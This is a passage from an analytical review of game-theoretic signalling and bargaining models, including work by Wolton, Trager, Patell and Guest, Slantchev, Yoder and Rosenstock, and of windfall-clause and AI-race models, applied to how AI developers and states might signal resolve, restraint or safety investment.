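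A rougher kind of signalling can still work. Suppose the group's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and a conflict again costs the government 0.4. Without signals, the government's best proposal is 0.5, and the three-eighths of groups with costs below 0.25 fight it. If groups with costs below 0.3 send a signal of 4/3 and the others send nothing, the government proposes 0.2 to those that signal and 0.6 to those that don't, and everyone accepts.

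Under Wolton's Proposition 3, an arrangement like this avoids all conflict only if it meets several requirements.

- Each signal must come from an unbroken band of types, so that all the groups sending one signal have lower costs than all those sending the next.
- The lowest-cost group in the higher band must not want to imitate the lower band.
- Every group in the lower band must find its signal worth the price. Checking only the ends of the band isn't enough in general, because groups with higher costs both gain more from signalling and pay more for it. In the example, a group at 0.1 pays 0.13 to avoid losing 0.20, while one at 0.29 pays 0.387 to avoid losing 0.39.
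- The government must prefer terms that even the lowest-cost group in each band will accept.

In the example, the government meets the last requirement because it fears conflict. If a conflict reduced its payoff by only 0.2, it would propose a bill of size 1 to the groups that signalled and fight all of them, because that would give it 0.3 rather than 0.2. Wolton considers the requirements so strict that only full separation, where it exists, can be expected to bring peace. The example suggests that partial separation can also bring peace, but only when the receiver would lose a lot from conflict.

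### Contracts that survive a race

To interpret these results for AI, we can return to the negotiation between Alder and Birch, in which Birch makes a final offer and only Alder knows its racing costs.

Suppose many of Alder's customers would stay even if it lost the race, because moving their data and retraining their staff would be too expensive. The race then isn't winner-take-all, but its possible results are still fixed, because Alder would keep the same customers after a defeat whatever Birch offered. Birch therefore learns nothing about Alder's racing costs from Alder's signals.

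Contracts could make the outcome of a race depend on the offer that was refused. Suppose Birch proposes a division of the available computing power and signs supply contracts for its own proposed share while Alder is considering the offer. If Alder refuses and the companies race, one of them may pull so far ahead that the contracts no longer matter. If neither does, the contracts stand and each company ends up with roughly the share Birch proposed.

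The table extends the earlier winner-take-all example to this case. Racing costs Alder 0.1 or 0.3, and each company is equally likely to take everything if the contracts don't stand. Any signal costs the high-cost Alder three times as much as the low-cost one.

| Chance that the contracts stand | Birch's share if it knows Alder is low-cost | Birch's share if it knows Alder is high-cost | Low-cost Alder's gain from recognition | High-cost Alder's gain from imitation | Can a signal separate them? |
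|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.33 | Yes |

Signalling becomes possible once the contracts have at least a one-in-three chance of standing. Even when that chance is 0.4, there is little room for it, because the low-cost Alder must spend at least 0.11 to deter imitation and will spend no more than 0.13. The size of the loser's share makes no difference here. If the loser kept 30 percent of the market whenever the contracts didn't stand, every figure in the table would be the same.

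A real company's racing costs could presumably be anywhere in a wide range, so Birch could learn at most which broad band Alder's costs fall into.

A developer could also signal by promising to give up part of the prize. *Signaling in a Rent‐Seeking Contest with One‐Sided Asymmetric Information* (2017) models a contest between two players, one of whom privately knows whether it values the prize highly. Before competing, that player can commit to give up either a fixed sum or a percentage of the prize if it wins. Either kind of promise can reveal whether the player values the prize highly, but they do so under different conditions and are made by opposite types of player. A rival would therefore have to interpret a pledge to donate a billion dollars of future profits differently from a pledge to donate a tenth of them.

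### What a large demand gives up

A statement can also be informative without lowering the sender's payoff if a deal could give each side part of what it wants. In Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, a state makes a demand, its target chooses one of three settlements, and the state then accepts the settlement or goes to war. The war is winner-take-all, so partial shares are possible only through a settlement.

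Suppose the settlements give the state 25, 50 or 75 percent of a territory. The state might accept any of these, fight unless it gets at least 50 percent, or fight unless it gets 75. The target might concede 75 percent to avoid a war, concede 50 but no more, or refuse to go beyond 25. Neither knows which type the other is.

Trager finds an equilibrium in which only the most determined states demand 75 percent of the territory and the others demand half. In the accompanying simulation, 20 percent of targets would concede 75 percent, 40 percent would concede half, and the rest would concede neither, so a state's prospects depend on what it demands.

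| Demand | Chance the target offers 75 percent | Chance it offers 50 percent | Chance it offers 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Demanding three-quarters of the territory eliminates any chance of an even split. A target that believes the state will fight for three-quarters gains nothing by offering half, because there would be a war anyway. In the simulation, a state that would fight for half the territory values half at 0.54, three-quarters at 0.77 and a war at 0.35. Its expected payoff is 0.46 if it asks for half and 0.43 if it exaggerates, so it tells the truth. States that would never fight also do better by asking for half, which overstates how determined they are.

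Suppose that 30 percent of states would accept anything, 50 percent would fight for half, and 20 percent would fight for three-quarters. When a state demands three-quarters, the target's belief that the state would fight for that much rises from 20 to 100 percent. When a state asks for half, the target's belief that the state would accept anything rises from 30 to 37.5 percent. States accept looking weaker because asking for half improves their chance of getting it. With these numbers, talking also lowers the chance of war from 40 to 36 percent.

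In most models of crisis signalling, a state shows its determination by risking war. In Trager's model, a state that makes a large demand risks only a worse offer and can still choose not to fight.

### When the size of a demand is informative

According to Trager, this mechanism requires both sides to share the gains from avoiding conflict. In Fearon's model, the better-informed country's rival can offer that country the bare minimum it would accept. If the target could do the same with each state here, a state that admitted it would settle for half would gain nothing from the deal and might as well demand more. The gains are more likely to be shared when there are few possible settlements or when both sides have to help carry out an agreement.

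A larger demand must also be less likely to succeed, even when the target believes it. In the simulation, 60 percent of targets would concede at least half. If more than about 26 percent would concede three-quarters, states that needed only half would start demanding everything, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

The second condition is more open to dispute. In the version with three settlements, it holds because the most determined states and targets have no deal that both prefer to war. Fearon's argument implies that such a deal should exist if the territory can be divided finely enough. Trager replies that real negotiators are often unsure whether any acceptable deal exists, as Britain and Germany were over Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. In another version of the model, the territory is fully divisible, and both sides must name the same division for anything to change.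 Demands can still be informative there if the most determined states push for terms that some targets will refuse.

Trager illustrates the mechanism with a crisis in 1859. The kingdom of Piedmont was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it disarm. A proposed compromise would have had Austria pull its troops back from the border in return. Austria refused in private diplomatic messages, and the British ambassador, Lord Loftus, had "not the smallest hope" that it would agree. On Trager's reading, Loftus inferred that Austria must be ready to fight, because it had rejected terms that Piedmont was much more likely to accept.

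Trager acknowledges that Loftus may have had other reasons, including a belief that Austria would not want to be caught bluffing. *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter in a later book, repeats the argument and the example. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11 16*, a discussion of that book by international security scholars, the political scientist Anne Sartori warns that diplomats' letters may not show exactly what they thought, since they also wrote to impress their superiors and promote their preferred policies, though she notes that Trager uses other evidence too.

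The Gulf War is a clearer example of a state giving up a concession it could probably have had. In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in 4 days and the whole of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on 2 days and 7, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon much of its equipment. The United States thereby gave up a slower withdrawal that Iraq was much more likely to carry out, which suggested that the faster timetable mattered a lot to it. Iraq already had plenty of other evidence of American determination, so the case doesn't show how much the demand added to that evidence.

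### Asking for one thing and giving up another

States can also convey what matters to them by choosing which of several issues to press. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) models a state that makes demands on two issues and may or may not care enough about each to fight for it. With only one such issue, statements alone would reveal nothing, because every state would claim to care about it.

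In the model's worked example, a state that would fight over only one issue says so, and the target always concedes that issue. If the state claimed to care about both, it would have a 64 percent chance of getting both and a 36 percent chance of getting neither and going to war. Its expected payoff is 45 if it is honest and 39.2 if it exaggerates. States that would fight over neither issue do claim to care about both, so that claim is less reliable. The target still raises its estimate of the chance that the state would fight over both after hearing it, from 36 to 69 percent.

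### Asking for a share instead of the lead

Applying these results to AI is again an interpretation. Suppose Alder and Birch are two states, or two companies that competition law allows to negotiate, discussing control of a jointly funded system. Alder can ask for equal control or for the lead. If they fail to agree, they race, and the winner may take everything.

If the conditions hold, Birch can learn something from Alder's request even though making it doesn't directly affect payoffs. By demanding the lead, Alder gives up a good chance of equal control, so Birch can infer that Alder would race rather than accept equality. If Alder asks for equal control, Birch learns that Alder probably wouldn't race for the lead and might accept even less. This requires Birch to be fairly unlikely to accept second place, because if Birch seemed ready to give way, Alder would demand the lead whatever it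 was willing to accept.

The result for two issues might also apply if the companies negotiate over both market share and a rule that lets inspectors examine each company's safety tests. If Alder gives up market share to secure the inspections, Birch learns that Alder values them highly. This assumes that Birch regards inspections as a concession and that Alder couldn't easily have obtained them without giving up market share. Alder might want inspections because it worries about disasters, or only because it wants to know what Birch is doing.

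### What the signals reveal about safety

In the contracts example, a costly signal would reveal Alder's cost of racing. In the negotiation over control, the size of Alder's demand would reveal its resolve, meaning the least it would accept in exchange for not racing. Birch can learn about Alder's safety investment from these signals only if that investment is correlated with Alder's racing costs or resolve.

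The correlation could be positive or negative. Alder may have a low racing cost because it has plenty of money and computing power. In the race model where each developer knows only its own capability, stronger developers invest more in safety, so a low racing cost would be reassuring. But Alder's racing cost may also be low because its managers don't worry about disasters, in which case the same signal would be a warning. If half of low-cost developers are strong and invest 0.8 in safety, and half are reckless and invest 0.2, they average 0.5. If high-cost developers also average 0.5, Birch should expect Alder to invest 0.5 even after a signal perfectly reveals Alder's racing cost.

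A demand for the lead is just as ambiguous. Alder may insist on leading because it expects to win comfortably and so can be careful, or because it cannot bear to come second and would take risks to avoid it. Birch would need separate evidence about Alder's capability or its managers' motives to tell which.

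## Which commitments can still carry information?

A rival's motives matter most when the rival may soon be too strong to resist. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI, and fears how the rival would use it, may attack first. The leading state then wants to show that it is harmless rather than determined.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could signal restraint, by which they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI systems that would make it easy. They claim only that foreign governments might fear such an advantage enough to act, not that AI will give any country one. They adapt Fearon's model of signalling in foreign policy and Robert Powell's work on wars that start because power is about to shift.

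### A promise not to use a decisive lead

The game has a leader and a rival. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating the rival, while an aggressive one would gain a lot, and only the leader knows which type it is.

1. The leader chooses the size of a signal, which can be zero.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack harms both sides and ends the game.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and either dominates the rival or holds back.

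Suppose, for illustration, that both sides get 0 if the leader holds back and −3 if the rival attacks. If the leader dominates, the rival gets −12 and an aggressive leader gets 10. A rival that sees no signal and thinks the leader is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained would get −6 on average by waiting, so it attacks. It would wait only if it put the chance of aggression at 25 percent or less.

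Patell and Guest compare sunk costs and tied hands, such as a public promise not to dominate the rival, with two other kinds of signal. Instalments are costs the leader pays later, whatever it does with its advantage, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs the leader pays now but recovers if it holds back, such as a deposit with a third party.

Sunk costs never separate restrained leaders from aggressive ones in this game. A restrained leader gains 3 if the rival believes it is harmless, because it avoids an attack. An aggressive leader gains 13, because it avoids the attack and then dominates the rival. An aggressive leader will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept. Instalments fail to separate the two for the same reason.

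This result assumes that a given signal reduces both types' payoffs by the same amount. An act could still distinguish the two types if it reduced an aggressive leader's payoff by more than about four times as much as a restrained leader's, for instance by destroying something that only a conqueror would value.

A leader that ties its hands incurs a penalty only if it dominates the rival. A restrained leader never does, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. Suppose the penalty is 11. An aggressive leader would then get 10 − 11 = −1 from domination and 0 from holding back, so it holds back and the rival can safely wait. A refundable deposit of 11 would work equally well. The promise prevents war by changing what the leader will do, but the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions because both types make the promise and keep it.

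A promise reveals the leader's type only if an aggressive leader would rather face an attack than make it. Patell and Guest suggest that an aggressive leader might prefer the attack because it fears that a rival it spares will catch up. The table is based on the assumptions that this fear lowers the aggressive leader's payoff from holding back by 4 and that the signal has a size of 15.

| Kind of signal | Restrained leader holds back | Aggressive leader dominates | Aggressive leader holds back |
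|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost or instalments | −15 | −5 | −19 |
| Tied hands or reducible cost | 0 | −5 | −4 |

A leader of either type gets −3 if it sends no signal and the rival attacks. Neither type would signal with a sunk cost or instalments, and only the restrained leader would signal with tied hands or a reducible cost.

Let b be the size of the signal, g an aggressive leader's gain from domination, c the cost of an attack and r the cost to an aggressive leader of holding back. Tied hands and reducible costs can separate the types only if b is at least g + c and r is at least c. When r is 0, these signals can make both types hold back if b is at least g. Separation still leads to conflict when the leader is aggressive, because its rival recognises its type and attacks.

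### Large enough, and for long enough

A promise can bind an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary public promises would meet this condition. Voters may not punish a government for breaking its word to an adversary, especially if the country benefits. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

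A deposit does not depend on anyone's disapproval, but it has other problems. A sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made rich. The leader could also wait for its refund before attacking, or seize the deposit by force. Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The deposit would then need no return date, and the host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

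Intentions can also change, because new people take office and power may change those who hold it. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained leader might become aggressive, the rival will wait only if the chance of this is no greater than its loss from attacking divided by its loss from being dominated, which is 3/12 in the example. They present this as a weakness of promises that both types make. But a forfeit of 11 also stops the aggressive leader, so a change of type would do no harm. The problem arises only if the new leaders would gain more from domination than they would forfeit.

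The game is also harsher than reality in one respect, because the leader is certain to gain its advantage. If the rival thought the chance was only 40 percent, it would expect to lose 2.4 on average by waiting, less than by attacking, so it would wait even without a promise. Patell and Guest expect real governments to have such doubts, so several weak measures together might be enough to prevent an attack.

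### Restraint is not safety investment

A state could show complete restraint towards its rivals and still build its systems carelessly. A promise not to dominate anyone gives no information about the state's safety investment, s, and would not reduce the harm from an accident.

Patell and Guest mention in a note that governments afraid of domination may develop AI more recklessly to keep up. This connects indirectly to the race models. In their terms, a rival that trusts the leader's restraint has lower enmity, η, and so less reason to cut corners.

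A developer could also use tied hands to make a promise about safety. In the earlier race between equals with m = 20, Alder got 0.06 if it kept a commitment to full safety and 0.68 if Birch believed the commitment and Alder broke it. A fine would therefore have to be about 0.62 of the prize to deter Alder from breaking it. If inspectors caught only half the breaches, the fine would have to be 1.24, more than the prize itself. At m = 4, a fine of 0.11 would be enough if inspectors caught every breach. These figures assume that somebody could still collect the fine after Alder had won.

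### Public vows and military build-ups

Tied hands can also help in bargaining before a fixed-outcome conflict, where Wolton showed that sunk costs reveal nothing. In the earlier winner-take-all example, a low-cost Alder accepted any offer that left Birch 0.6 or less. Suppose Alder publicly vows not to leave Birch more than half, and would lose 0.2 in reputation by breaking the vow. Alder would now get −0.8 from accepting an offer that leaves Birch 0.6 and −0.6 from racing, so it would refuse the offer. Birch expects only 0.4 from a race, so it does better to offer an even split. Alder gains 0.1 from the vow, whereas a sunk cost would not change the minimum terms it accepts or, therefore, Birch's offer.

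A high-cost Alder would also want to make this vow, so a vow can be worth making without being informative. In the later paper on decentralised information transmission, Wolton finds that audience costs, the penalties a government suffers for breaking a public commitment, can transmit information when the receiver values peace enough. A military build-up can also inform a rival, but only as a by-product of a country's effort to become stronger.

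*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) models military moves as both a sunk cost and a way of tying hands. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves a country's chance of winning, which makes the country more willing to fight. In the model, a defender holds a territory and decides how large a force to raise. A challenger, which alone knows how much it wants the territory, then gives up or raises its own force. If it raises one, the defender can concede or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down.

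In one of Slantchev's simulations, the challenger loses very little by fighting, and the value it places on the territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Territory's value to the challenger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | The challenger gives up |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | The challenger raises a force suited to its own valuation, and the countries fight |
| Above 0.55 | The challenger raises a large force, and the defender concedes |

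Each challenger in the middle group raises a force of a different size, so the defender knows exactly how much the challenger wants the territory. The two sides still fight, because by then both are strong enough to prefer fighting to backing down. War occurs 19 percent of the time, and no private information remains when it begins.

If fighting harms the challenger much more, the simulation produces bluffs but no wars. All challengers that value the territory at 0.33 or more raise the same force, and the defender always concedes, although 13 percent of these challengers would have backed down. The defender could raise enough troops to deter every bluffer, but doing so would cost more than it was worth.

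The two countries in Slantchev's model cannot divide the territory, which makes costly signals possible, as in the crisis models that Tarar and Leventoğlu discussed.

If we apply the model to AI developers, buying computing power resembles mobilisation because both cost money and improve the chance of winning. A large purchase might convince Birch that Alder is determined to race, but it would not be evidence that Alder would be careful during the race or restrained after it.

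### Why harmlessness is harder to show than resolve

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it of one's resolve. Part of the reason is that a rising state has an incentive to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, for example, China had made few attempts to overturn the international order, but some American observers saw that even a hostile China would have behaved this way, since cooperation let it keep growing without opposition. A threat from a rising state is easier to believe, because a state willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger.

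Reassurance can also put an honest state at risk. A determined state loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat it means to carry out, and any weapons it buys to show its resolve are still useful to it. But a peaceful state that disarms or lets itself depend on a rival's trade becomes more vulnerable, including to other countries. It may therefore send only weak signals, which a hostile state can copy with little sacrifice.

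Public promises seem to help less too. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. But the evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

It is also difficult to work out which issue explains a state's behaviour. In Trager's model of bargaining over two issues, a state benefits from revealing which one it cares about more. A hostile state trying to seem harmless has the opposite incentive, and will blame its aggression on something its rival considers unimportant. In the 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany claimed it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

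Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. For example, a declining state can impose limited containment on a rising state regardless of how the rising state behaves, which leaves a hostile state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly. Yoder compares the signals that scholars have proposed rather than counting those that states have sent, and acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question.

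If we apply Yoder's argument to AI, the rising state is a developer that is pulling ahead. Alder's cooperation today would be weak evidence of how it would use a decisive lead. Slowing down to reassure Birch would also make an honest Alder less secure, since Birch might overtake it. If Alder kept a system's details secret, Birch could not easily tell whether Alder was preventing misuse or hiding a dangerous capability.

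### What keeps signals of good intent honest

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) considers a much wider range of signals. Beneficence signals are all the ways AI developers can show that their technology and methods are likely to benefit society, including ethical principles, scores on fairness tests, statements about reducing harm and agreements to independent audits. A developer's ordinary conduct and omissions can also be signals, even if it does not intend them to be.

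The people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but the company may still have incentives to act against them. Rosenstock therefore recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot do the same. Bright colours can be faked, as they are by some harmless frogs that look like poisonous ones.

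When a signal can be faked, a cost can help keep it honest, provided honest senders can bear it. Rosenstock draws on an earlier model, built with Cailin O'Connor, of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can apologise after failing to cooperate. Cooperation can evolve if apologies are costly or hard to fake, players meet often enough, and some are willing to accept apologies at the outset despite the risk of exploitation.

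This depends on repeated interaction, so it applies less well to a race for a decisive lead. A developer about to win permanently has much less reason to protect a reputation for honest safety reports than one that expects to compete over many releases. Patell and Guest find the same problem with public promises.

A signal can also stop being informative once people reward it. If regulators favour developers with high scores on a safety test, developers may train their systems to pass the test without making them safer. Rosenstock suggests that a variety of measures would be harder to game than any single one.

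Rosenstock also proposes changes to the race models, but does not solve a new model or test one against data. Stafford and Trager represent knowledge sharing as a single amount. Because different pieces of evidence support different conclusions, a richer model would let developers choose what to share and how. Rosenstock would also add signals to the prisoner's dilemma that Askell and colleagues use to describe responsible development, because signals can make cooperation easier when players meet repeatedly.

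Some race models include commitments to behave safely. Rosenstock doubts that asking how to make them credible is the best approach, since every company wants the benefits of a promise without the burden of keeping it. It may be more useful to judge a company's trustworthiness from what it reveals in the course of its work.

### Can verification replace trust?

If a rival cannot judge the leader's intentions, it might instead check what the leader can do. Patell and Guest call an act that makes domination difficult or impossible a foreclosure guarantee. Examples are AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities and weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. If the rival could be certain that such a guarantee worked, it would no longer matter whether the leader was restrained or aggressive.

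The rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help dominate it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the leader's territory. Even after a system passed inspection, its operators might cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, or use it to develop an unrestricted successor. The system could also contribute to ordinary research that led to new weapons.

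Yoder points to formal models in which transparency and international institutions make reassurance easier, but only under limited conditions. Rosenstock is warier of relying on surveillance and punishment, because companies will keep looking for loopholes, and would prefer to arrange incentives so that a company does best by behaving well. Such incentives are hard to create for a developer that expects to escape all later consequences by winning, so the case for inspection is strongest when a lead might be decisive.

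Inspectors can check safety investment more directly than restraint. They can examine the safety tests that a developer has already run, and can return for each new system. The leader decides whether to show restraint only after it has gained its advantage. Until then, inspectors can check only whether it could dominate its rival and whether it would face a penalty for doing so.

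## Does sharing the prize raise safety investment, and is the AI market shared?

A developer that would keep part of the market after losing a race has less reason to cut safety investment to avoid losing. This effect is large in the race model and doesn't depend on signalling. The table gives the disaster risk for two developers with μ = 2 and infinite decisiveness.

| Enmity (η) | Loser's payoff if the winner's system is safe | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
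|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities and Alder leads by 0.3. If the loser gets nothing, Alder can invest only 0.3 in safety, as before. If the loser's payoff is 0.5, Alder can invest 0.6. Birch could then overtake Alder by cutting its own safety investment to just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth no more to Birch than losing, which is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3.

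Lower enmity also makes it less dangerous for developers to know each other's capabilities. Public information adds about eight percentage points to the risk when η is 1 but only about four when η is 0.5, and it reduces the risk when η is below about 0.29. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety investment is Δ/η, so cutting η from 1 to 0.25 can quadruple it. When capabilities are private, each developer invests x/(1 + η) in safety, so the same cut raises investment by at most 60 percent.

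Sharing the prize doesn't help every pair of rivals. If decisiveness is infinite and two developers know they are level, both still cut safety to zero at any enmity above zero. In simulations, Emery and colleagues find that bitter rivalry does more harm in decisive races, where cutting corners is more likely to bring victory.

In the model, the winner gets 1 whatever the enmity, so lowering η raises the loser's payoff without reducing the winner's. But the developers' choices depend only on the ratio between the two payoffs, so they choose the same safety levels when a fixed prize is split two-thirds to the winner and one-third to the loser as when η is 0.5. With public information, this split raises each developer's average payoff from 0.29 to 0.39, because disasters are less common. But a developer that knows it leads by more than about 0.67 does worse. With a lead of 0.8, for example,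 it would get 0.8 if the winner kept the whole prize and 0.67 if it had to share.

### Promising the winnings away

The winner could also give part of the prize to somebody other than the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the race model. Under such a clause, companies agree in advance that whichever of them makes extremely large profits from AI will donate a set share to good causes.

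The effect depends on how much the companies value those causes. Suppose the loser otherwise gets nothing, the winner donates half of its prize, and each unit donated is worth 0.6 to either company. The winner then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the loser gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. These payoffs have the same ratio as at an enmity of 0.625, so with μ = 2 and public information the disaster risk falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Despite the donation, each company's average payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40.

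If the winner donates everything, both companies get 0.6 whoever wins, so neither has a reason to race and both choose full safety. Before learning their capabilities, both would sign a clause requiring this if a donated unit were worth more than 0.29 to them. In Bova and colleagues' less dangerous example, with η = 0.5, it would have to be worth about 0.6. Companies are therefore more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, since they have less to lose. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that none can benefit from the calmer race without signing.

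Bova and colleagues' payoff formulas cast doubt on their conclusion that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Suppose Alder has signed away the whole prize and then finds that it leads by 0.8. Without the clause, it would invest 0.8 in safety and win, for a payoff of 0.8. With the clause, it gets 0.6. In this example, any leader ahead by more than 0.6 would prefer no clause, and about half of all pairs have such a leader.

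Alder might accept a smaller donation. If the winner gave away only 29 percent, Birch would no longer gain by overtaking Alder, even if Alder were fully safe, and Alder would get 0.88. Bova and colleagues show that such a compromise exists whenever the leader is not already fully safe and a donated unit is worth at least 0.5. A leader who is more than 1 ahead would refuse any clause. A company that had won decisively might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise.

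Bova and colleagues leave out the case where each company knows only its own capability, because signing would then act as a signal. In their example, a company with the highest possible capability expects a payoff of 1 without a clause and 0.6 with a full one, so it would refuse to sign. Eagerness to sign could therefore suggest weakness, so a company that wanted investors to think it was winning might not sign.

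### Dividing the market as the race goes on

Companies usually earn money during a race as well as at the end. The game in the laboratory experiments, in which players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, comes from an evolutionary model that includes both kinds of income. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers divide a market worth 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. The speeds and the cost of safety are the same as in the experiments, but the first to finish wins 10,000, and any Unsafe developer, not only the winner, risks losing its earnings to a setback.

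Han and colleagues compare a race of 100 rounds with one of a million. In the short race, the final prize is worth 100 for each round of safe development, so the market hardly matters. When the chance of a setback exceeds 33 percent, both developers would earn more if both were Safe. But Unsafe development still tends to spread until that chance reaches 78 percent, because it benefits each developer individually.

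In the long race the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and nearly all income comes from the market. If nobody detects unsafe behaviour, two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones once the chance of a setback exceeds 50 percent. But Unsafe development still spreads among developers that always play Safe until that chance reaches about 64 percent. Developers are therefore less careful than they would collectively like only between 50 and about 64 percent, a much narrower range than in the short race. This range disappears if some developers start Safe and then copy their rival's last move, because these imitators can displace Unsafe developers when the chance of a setback is 50 percent or higher.

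In the long race, the rule for dividing the market still rewards haste. A Safe developer facing an Unsafe one gets 1.6 of the 4 units and pays 1 for safety, while the Unsafe developer gets 2.4 and pays nothing. If they split the market evenly whatever their speed, the dangerous range would again disappear. A market with several companies can still punish caution if customers quickly move to whichever has the newest system.

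Monitoring can make developers in the long race more careful than is good for their earnings. If an Unsafe developer has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, and earns nothing in a round when it is caught, Safe development spreads even when the chance of a setback is below 33 percent. In that range, both developers would earn more by hurrying. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk in long races, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. An extension lets setbacks hurt other competitors too, but still leaves out people outside the race who would suffer from an accident and might prefer the extra caution.

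Real companies also compete in different numbers of markets. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results barely change when every player has four neighbours, but Unsafe development becomes less common in both short and long races when a few players have many more rivals than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could then influence the whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected companies.

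### More developers with smaller shares

Two models from 2026 suggest that a market with more companies is less safe, even if no single company can take it all.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the industry's value into a part that each laboratory keeps no matter who leads and a commercial prize that only one laboratory wins. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everyone's value, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the loss. The basic case has three laboratories, and the prize is half of the industry's value.

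| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, prize is half of total value | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter of total value | 8% | 49% |
| Prize is three-quarters of total value | 95% | 81% |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Four laboratories | 95% | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
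| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Halving the share of the payoff that depends on winning slows the laboratories sharply. Halving how much a head start improves the chance of winning has almost the same effect, because the reward for speed depends on the product of the two. A laboratory that expected to keep more of its business after losing would therefore slow down about as much as one that thought a month's lead mattered less.

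The rows for two and four laboratories show why adding laboratories is different from sharing the prize. Each new laboratory brings some secure value of its own, so the prize falls from 60 percent of the total with two laboratories to 43 percent with four. But each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. These two effects outweigh the effect of the smaller prize.

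The figures describe a scenario in which the starting probability is 75 percent, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the contest is set so that three laboratories spend exactly half their computing power on research. The contest matters less when the starting probability is 25 percent. Making the prize independent of speed then closes 69 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the basic case. If each laboratory first comes to count all of the danger it creates, and the contest is then removed, removing it closes only 20 and 39 percent of the difference.

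The model also fixes safety work at 5 percent of computing power, so sharing the prize allows more time but leaves safety effort unchanged. When the model instead requires 25 percent, the laboratories take the extra computing power from customers and race harder, devoting 75 percent to capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. A faster pace can therefore cancel part of the benefit of more safety work.

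*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if somebody reaches AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Each company has a smaller chance of coming first rather than a guaranteed share of the market, and the losers do not gain customers, contracts or income when there are more of them.

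Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. The same number determines whether extra resources help. With few competitors, they can let companies spend more on both speed and safety, so restricting computing power could backfire.

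This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to keep up. A company that cuts corners only because its rivals do would have the same reason to ask for regulation, so such a request is weak evidence that a company is investing in safety.

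The two models differ in whether a new laboratory adds computing power. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every laboratory has its own, so a fourth adds to the total. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among the laboratories. Both find that more competition raises risk. If the first model assumes that the danger from each laboratory's work stays the same however many laboratories there are, they may slow down as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in the cases calculated, because there are more sources of danger.

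### When customers pay for safety

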